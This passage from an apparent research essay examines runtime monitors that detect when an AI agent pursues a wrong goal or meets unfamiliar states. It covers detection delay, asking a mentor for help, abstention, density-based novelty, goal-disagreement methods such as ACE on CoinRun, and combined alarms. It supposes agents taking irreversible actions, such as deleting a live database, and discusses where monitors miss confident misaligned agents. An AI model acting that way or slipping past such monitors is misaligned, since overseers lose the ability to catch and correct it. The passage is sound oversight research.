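For a warning to be useful, after the first visible sign of the shift, the method must gather enough evidence and the supervisor must respond before the agent does something irreversible. If an agent receives the first sign that it is working on a live database five steps before it deletes the data, a method that needs 20 steps of evidence is too slow.

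AUROC doesn't measure how soon a detector raises an alarm. On the lunar lander, the ensemble dynamics model PEDM had the best average AUROC but took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, while the window statistics took 49. When every movement was too large, the window statistics raised the alarm after 27 steps with an AUROC of 0.899, nearly as good as PEDM's 0.927.

A fast detector can still be a poor one. For the fault that occurred only when the main engine fired, CUSUM was the fastest detector, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than chance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* points out that a detector that instantly flags every run has a very short detection time but is useless.

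If the designer can list the irreversible acts in advance, the monitor could check the score only before those acts. With five such acts in a 1,000-step task, a false alarm rate of 1% per check keeps false alarms to about 5% of tasks. Checking every step would require a rate of 0.005% per step to achieve the same, so the threshold can be far less strict. However, the score must still show the novelty at the moment of the check. Using the highest score since the last check effectively tests every step again, which would bring back the stricter threshold.

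The agent also needs something safe to do after the alarm. People respond slowly, so Plaut suggests that the agent do nothing or follow a fallback policy until help arrives.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

This kind of caution has theoretical support. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can approach its mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreversible. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, cannot restart and never observes its reward. When it asks for help, the mentor shows what they would do in the current state.

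At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent finds the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks for help, copies the mentor and stores the new example. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It also asks for help at random times to improve the proposals.

This test is more specific than ordinary novelty detection because it depends on the proposed action. A CoinRun agent would have to ask for help before running to the right, past a coin, unless the mentor had run right in a similar state.

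Over T steps in a state space with n dimensions, the number of requests and the total shortfall in reward both grow no faster than about

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

ignoring logarithmic factors. Both therefore shrink towards zero as a share of T. The proof assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, and it relies on a condition called local generalization:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

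Here m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a there. If L is 0.2 and two states are 0.05 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other changes that chance by at most one percentage point. Plaut and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the agent can't reliably avoid catastrophe without this condition, even under other standard assumptions.

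The bound weakens quickly with more dimensions. Ignoring constants, over a million steps it allows requests on 3% of steps with one dimension, 53% with ten, and 99.9% with CoinRun's 12,288 pixel values. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but expect that starting with existing examples could improve the bounds considerably.

### Abstaining when no mentor is available

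Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option to abstain. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar conditions. At each step it either follows that policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, or abstains and earns 0. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is.

The algorithm always abstains beyond a distance of ln T, where T is the number of steps. For a million steps, that distance is 13.8. It divides the region within that distance into small cubes and follows the policy in each cube until the results show that the average reward there is negative. Its total loss compared with always making the better choice grows more slowly than T. The proof assumes that inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the reward changes gradually with distance, and that the policy earns a positive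 reward at the origin.

They also prove that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee a low loss if every input is very far from the origin. The policy might work perfectly there or cause enormous losses, and the agent can't find out which without trying it.

The agent in the model learns from the true reward after it acts, so applying the model to an agent with the wrong goal requires someone to measure that reward in deployment. Abstaining must also be safe, but a car at speed can't safely stop steering.

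Language-model agents can often stop more easily. Plaut reports a test in which 12 models could quit simulated tasks that used software tools. Detailed instructions about when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered the helpfulness score by 0.03. The models judged the risk themselves, without a novelty score. Plaut cautions that the safety-conscious wording may explain the improvement, because the test didn't separate its effect from that of the option to quit.

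### Is a density a measure of similarity?

Both theorems assume the agent knows exact distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Plaut leaves open whether standard detectors in effect compute similarity in a suitable space.

Kernel density estimation comes close. If the bumps it places on the n training states are Gaussian with width h, and d is the distance to the nearest of those states, then

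d²/(2h²) + c ≤ −log p(x) ≤ d²/(2h²) + c + log n

where c is the same for every input. With 15,000 training states, log n is 9.6, so the distance term dominates once an input is more than about 4.4 bump widths from all of them. A designer could fit a separate estimate to the states in which the mentor chose each action, which would roughly reproduce the test in the first theorem.

Flows and other neural density models offer no such link, because they can assign high density to inputs far from all their training data, as they did with the house numbers. A typicality test or complexity correction may improve the ranking, but the score still doesn't measure distance from the training data.

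Even an exact distance may not help if it is measured in pixel space. Moving the coin changes about 150 of the 12,288 pixel values, by the earlier estimate of its size, yet the mentor may run left instead of right. If missing the coin counted as a catastrophe, local generalization would require a very large L, and the bound on the agent's losses grows in proportion to L. A list of object positions would suit the theorem better because it has far fewer dimensions.

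### Disagreement between possible goals

A designer could instead look for situations in which the training data leave the right behaviour undecided. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface. If a vase is now on that surface, the training data don't show whether breaking it is good, bad or neutral. A novelty alarm might go off for a vase or for an unfamiliar spoon, whereas an alarm based on disagreement would go off only if goals that fit the training data call for different behaviour, as they do in a distinguishing situation.

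Armstrong and colleagues applied this idea to CoinRun with the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). After the usual training, the agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. It mostly moved right, and it saved the images from the first 50 steps. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

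A person can choose between the two reward functions by looking at one high-scoring image for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the changed levels, using the chosen function as its reward. In a test on 50,000 levels, it got the coin in 71.70% of them, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A "prudent" version, which maximised the average of the two functions without a human choice, got the coin in 65.42%. In a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

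This is good evidence that unlabelled images from a new environment can reveal an ambiguity in the training reward. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the standard agent had no extra training on the changed levels. Exploring the new levels first was harmless in CoinRun, but elsewhere it could cause the damage a warning is meant to prevent. Armstrong and colleagues used the two reward functions to retrain the agent, not to raise alarms while it was running.

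ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it finds its hypotheses. Armstrong and colleagues describe a related method, DivDis, which trains one model with several outputs and penalises them for making related predictions on unlabelled data. A penalty like this is probably necessary, since separately trained copies of the CoinRun agent might all learn to run right.

### Combining novelty and disagreement

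A monitor could require a second signal as well as novelty before raising an alarm. FIPER, the system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), requires both novelty and uncertainty about the robot's next actions. It had the highest accuracy and the shortest detection time of the methods compared in five environments. But an agent pursuing the wrong goal may be certain about its actions, so requiring uncertainty could suppress a correct novelty alarm. Disagreement between goals is a better second signal for that failure.

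The detector discussed earlier catches 80% of the tasks that expose a wrong goal and raises false alarms on 5% of the others. A disagreement test might confirm 90% of the cases it catches and raise false alarms on 2% of ordinary tasks. If the two kinds of false alarm are independent, raising an alarm only when both signals are present cuts false alarms to 0.1% of ordinary tasks, and 42% of alarms are real. If every false alarm from the disagreement test occurs on a task that also looks novel, only 3.5% are real. Römer and colleagues claim only the single-score bound for their combined alarm because their two signals aren't independent.

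Requiring both signals also means missing everything that either test misses. A density score for the whole frame would probably miss the coin, so the disagreement test would have to work without it. One way is to estimate how much the agent would lose under another possible goal. If A is the goal the agent pursues and B another goal that fits the training data, the loss is

Δ(x) = V_B(x, π_B) − V_B(x, π_A)

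where V_B(x, π) is the expected return under goal B from following policy π from situation x. With A as reaching the wall and B as getting the coin, the loss is about zero in an ordinary level. With a misplaced coin, an agent that runs right still gets it in somewhat more than half of levels, so the average loss is roughly 0.4 coins. A good estimate of Δ could rise as soon as the coin came into view, before the two policies chose different actions.

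Such estimates come from learned models, which may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. A novelty score could serve as a separate alarm for inputs so unusual that the estimates under both goals are unreliable. It could also select unfamiliar frames for generating new hypotheses, which a person would then choose between. If the coffee robot's two hypotheses are "make coffee quickly" and "make coffee without spilling any", both may favour knocking the vase aside. The disagreement test would not trigger, and the unfamiliar vase would be the only sign that the robot needed to ask.
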